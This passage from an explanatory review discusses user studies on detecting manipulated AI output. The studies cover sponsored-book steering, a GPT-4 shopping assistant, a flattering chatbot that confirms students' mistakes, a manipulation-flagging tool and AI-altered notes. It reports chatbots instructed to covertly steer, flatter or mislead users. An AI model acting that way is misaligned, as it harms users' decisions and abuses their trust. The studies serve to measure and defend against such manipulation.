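Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort checking takes, which fits the cost-benefit rule. A person can look over a letter or a search result quickly, but checking travel options or whether an email is authentic takes more work.

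The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The tasks differed in many ways besides how much effort checking took. Judging by the group sizes, only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is three people. A direct test would keep the task the same and give half the participants an easier way to check, such as a link to the transport company's own fare.

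Participants who saw the reminder or the alert but noticed nothing wrong often reported trusting AI more afterwards, and several said the warnings made the system seem well protected. Security alerts at work could therefore make staff less suspicious of anything the alerts miss.

### Assistants with something to sell

A chatbot can serve its operator's hidden aim without saying anything false. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked people to choose an eBook that they would receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. In one version, they told a chatbot to persuade people to pick those books. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), the two experiments had 2,012 participants, and people chose sponsored books substantially more often when the chatbot tried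 to persuade them than when the books were placed high in ordinary search results.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that fewer than one in four participants noticed a chatbot steering them toward sponsored books, and that "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the steering's effect. But when participants could give up their book for $1, those the chatbot had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep it. The sponsored books may have suited them well enough.

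That makes this kind of manipulation hard to find by looking for errors. An assistant might recommend a market data provider that paid for the recommendation and leave out a cheaper one. The recommended provider exists, its prices are correct and its data may be good, so an analyst who checked the statements in the answer would not discover the omission.

Noticing the steering doesn't remove its effect either. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had a GPT-4 shopping assistant steer people towards one of two products. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had steered them the other way. The effect was smaller but still significant among people who noticed the steering. They still had to choose a product, and may have had no other information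 to base their choice on.

### Assistants that agree with the user's mistakes

With flattery, the mistake starts with the user. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Invisible Saboteurs* with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. The students had 10 to 15 minutes to fix each of two faulty prediction models. For one they used a chatbot told to support their beliefs, and for the other a chatbot without that instruction. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and were similarly accurate when a question contained no misconception.

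Students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the ordinary chatbot but only 4.8% with the flattering one, which was statistically no better than leaving the model alone. They asked mistaken questions about as often with either chatbot and relied on both similarly. They did worse with the flattering chatbot because it confirmed their mistakes, so they spent more time on fixes that didn't help.

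Flattery probably explains less of this gap than it appears to. Another AI model had seen the solutions and told both chatbots which of the student's beliefs were wrong. The chatbot without instructions to flatter therefore had more information than an ordinary assistant, which might not have recognised the same mistakes.

When asked afterwards to compare the chatbots, 12 students said they had noticed no difference and five named something unrelated, such as tone or formatting. These 17 are the 71% who did not notice the flattery. The other seven described one chatbot as more agreeable, or as less likely to suggest other ideas. People at work usually have no second chatbot to compare with, so they might notice flattery even less. But half of the students recalled chatbots outside the study contradicting themselves in order to agree, so flattery may become more obvious with longer use.

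The students had a useful check, since they could rerun the model after each change and see its scores. This could show them that a fix had failed, but not that the chatbot had endorsed a wrong diagnosis. They seem to have sensed that the work had gone badly, because they rated their improvement lower after using the flattering chatbot. But they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and some blamed their own questions for the poor result.

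An analyst can run into the same problem in non-technical work. If they ask why the heat pump market grew by 17% last year, a flattering assistant will supply reasons even if the market shrank. Asking how much the market grew or shrank gives the assistant no opinion to agree with. Two of the students said they ask chatbots for alternatives or for the weaknesses of an idea, but the experiment did not test whether that helps. Users also don't always accept a correction. One student rejected the ordinary chatbot's correct diagnosis and kept their own.

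### A tool that flags manipulation

If people don't notice manipulation, a separate program could check for it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested this idea in August 2026 with 150 US adults on Prolific. Participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers scripted 10 of its 28 messages to steer the user, for example by flattering them, favouring a brand or claiming to have human memories. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative.

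Two groups received a briefing about such tactics before they started, and one of these also wrote an example. For two other groups, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when the program detected manipulation. One could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. A fifth group had no help. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from that group.

| Group (30 people each) | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered suggestions followed |
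|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7%* |
| Warning that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Across all groups, 120 of the 150 people flagged none of the manipulative messages. A warning that people could dismiss led them to follow fewer of the suggestions meant to steer them, but they did not flag more messages or report greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. Flagging may understate what they noticed, because someone who has just seen a warning about a message has little reason to report it. The warning that required a reply did not help significantly, but the difference between the two warnings could be due to chance.

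The clearest benefit came when people chose between two real hotels near each other in Paris. The chatbot favoured the one that cost more and had a lower Google rating. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the warning. Participants could easily have compared the hotels using the links to their Google listings, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report who did. The people who saw the warning may have checked the listings, or they may just have become wary of whatever the chatbot recommended.

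Wariness alone would be less useful with other suggestions, because a suggestion that follows a compliment can still be a good one. The researchers don't report whether warned participants also rejected more of the chatbot's ordinary suggestions. The experiment therefore shows that the warning reduced the chatbot's influence, but it clearly shows better decisions only in the hotel choice.

The program also made mistakes. In the group that could dismiss its warnings, it missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 scripted messages and gave a false alarm on 4.1 of the other 18, so almost a third of its warnings were false. The chatbot did not always follow the script. Two reviewers, working separately, each found manipulation in 88% of a sample of the scripted messages and 2% of the others. The program may therefore have been right not to flag some of the scripted messages, but this explains few of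 the false alarms. The program matched the script on 92% of messages in a test before the experiment and on about 80% during it.

False alarms would be a much bigger problem in ordinary use, where manipulation is presumably rarer than one message in three. If one message in 100 were manipulative and the program kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would give about 26 false alarms for every manipulative message it caught.

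### Reviewers who expected manipulation

People might do better if they knew that some of the material in front of them was false. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (July 2026), Yadav and Yadav studied a related case, using doctors' notes rather than an assistant's answers. They asked 116 US adults to imagine that they were teaching assistants deciding whether to accept notes from students who had missed an exam. Each person judged three notes that the researchers had altered with AI and three unaltered ones, knowing that AI might have altered some of them.

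The people checking the notes found 125 of the 348 altered ones, or 36%. Of the notes they flagged, 45.1% were altered, so they must also have flagged about 152 of the 348 unaltered notes, or 44%. They judged 46% of all the notes correctly, slightly less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

People may have been more suspicious of the unaltered notes because these were templates from the internet that could contain placeholder names such as John Doe. The alterations replaced details like these with realistic ones, so an altered note may have looked more genuine than the original. Yadav and Yadav also used only altered notes in which they had found no unintended changes, so a careful reader had little to find.

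The warning gave people a reason to be suspicious but no evidence to act on. They saw only an image and could not call the clinic, the obvious way to check a real note. The study therefore shows how badly people do when they judge by eye, but doesn't test how well they would do if they cross-checked. Everyone was warned, so it also can't show whether the warning helped.

*Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) describes an older experiment that also warned participants. In 2023, visitors to a mathematics event and a machine learning conference played a quiz with hints from Meta's Llama 2 model. They knew that hints could be misleading, but not how often. They followed 459 of the 1,373 misleading hints, or 33%.

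The researchers counted the other two-thirds as detected manipulation, but those players had only chosen a different answer from the one hinted, and many may already have known the right one. Players who had seen a higher share of truthful hints were less likely to reject a misleading one. Someone who tampers with a usually reliable assistant may therefore benefit from users' existing trust in it.

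### What the experiments measured

The table lists what each of these experiments measured. The two shopping studies fit the same pattern because they recorded what people chose and whether they noticed the steering.

| Study | Checking | Finding a fault | Recognising manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Only general habits, by questionnaire | Noticed anything unusual | Described the attack |
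| Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Could rerun the model, but no count of checks | Improvement in the model | Described the flattery in an interview |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Could open hotel listings, but no count of checks | Rejected the suggestion | Flagged the message |
| Yadav and Yadav | Judged by eye only | Flagged the note | Not separate from finding a fault |
| Wilczyński and colleagues | Not measured | Chose another answer | Not measured |

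These studies mostly measure suspicion and its effect on decisions. None reports how often people compared a manipulated answer with an outside source, or how often that comparison exposed the manipulation. So the low rates could mean that people rarely check, that their checks fail, or both.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving every participant the same wrong market figure with a link beside it. For some, the link would lead to a report that contradicts the figure, as often happens with an honest mistake. For others, it would lead to a report chosen because it supports the figure. Software would record who opened the link and who searched further, and researchers would check the final work to see who corrected the figure. They would also include some correct figures to measure how often people reject correct answers.

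It is also unclear what people do after they discover manipulation. An analyst who learns that a manufacturer influenced one figure should recheck the assistant's other figures, including those already found to match the sources it supplied, but none of these experiments tested whether people do that.
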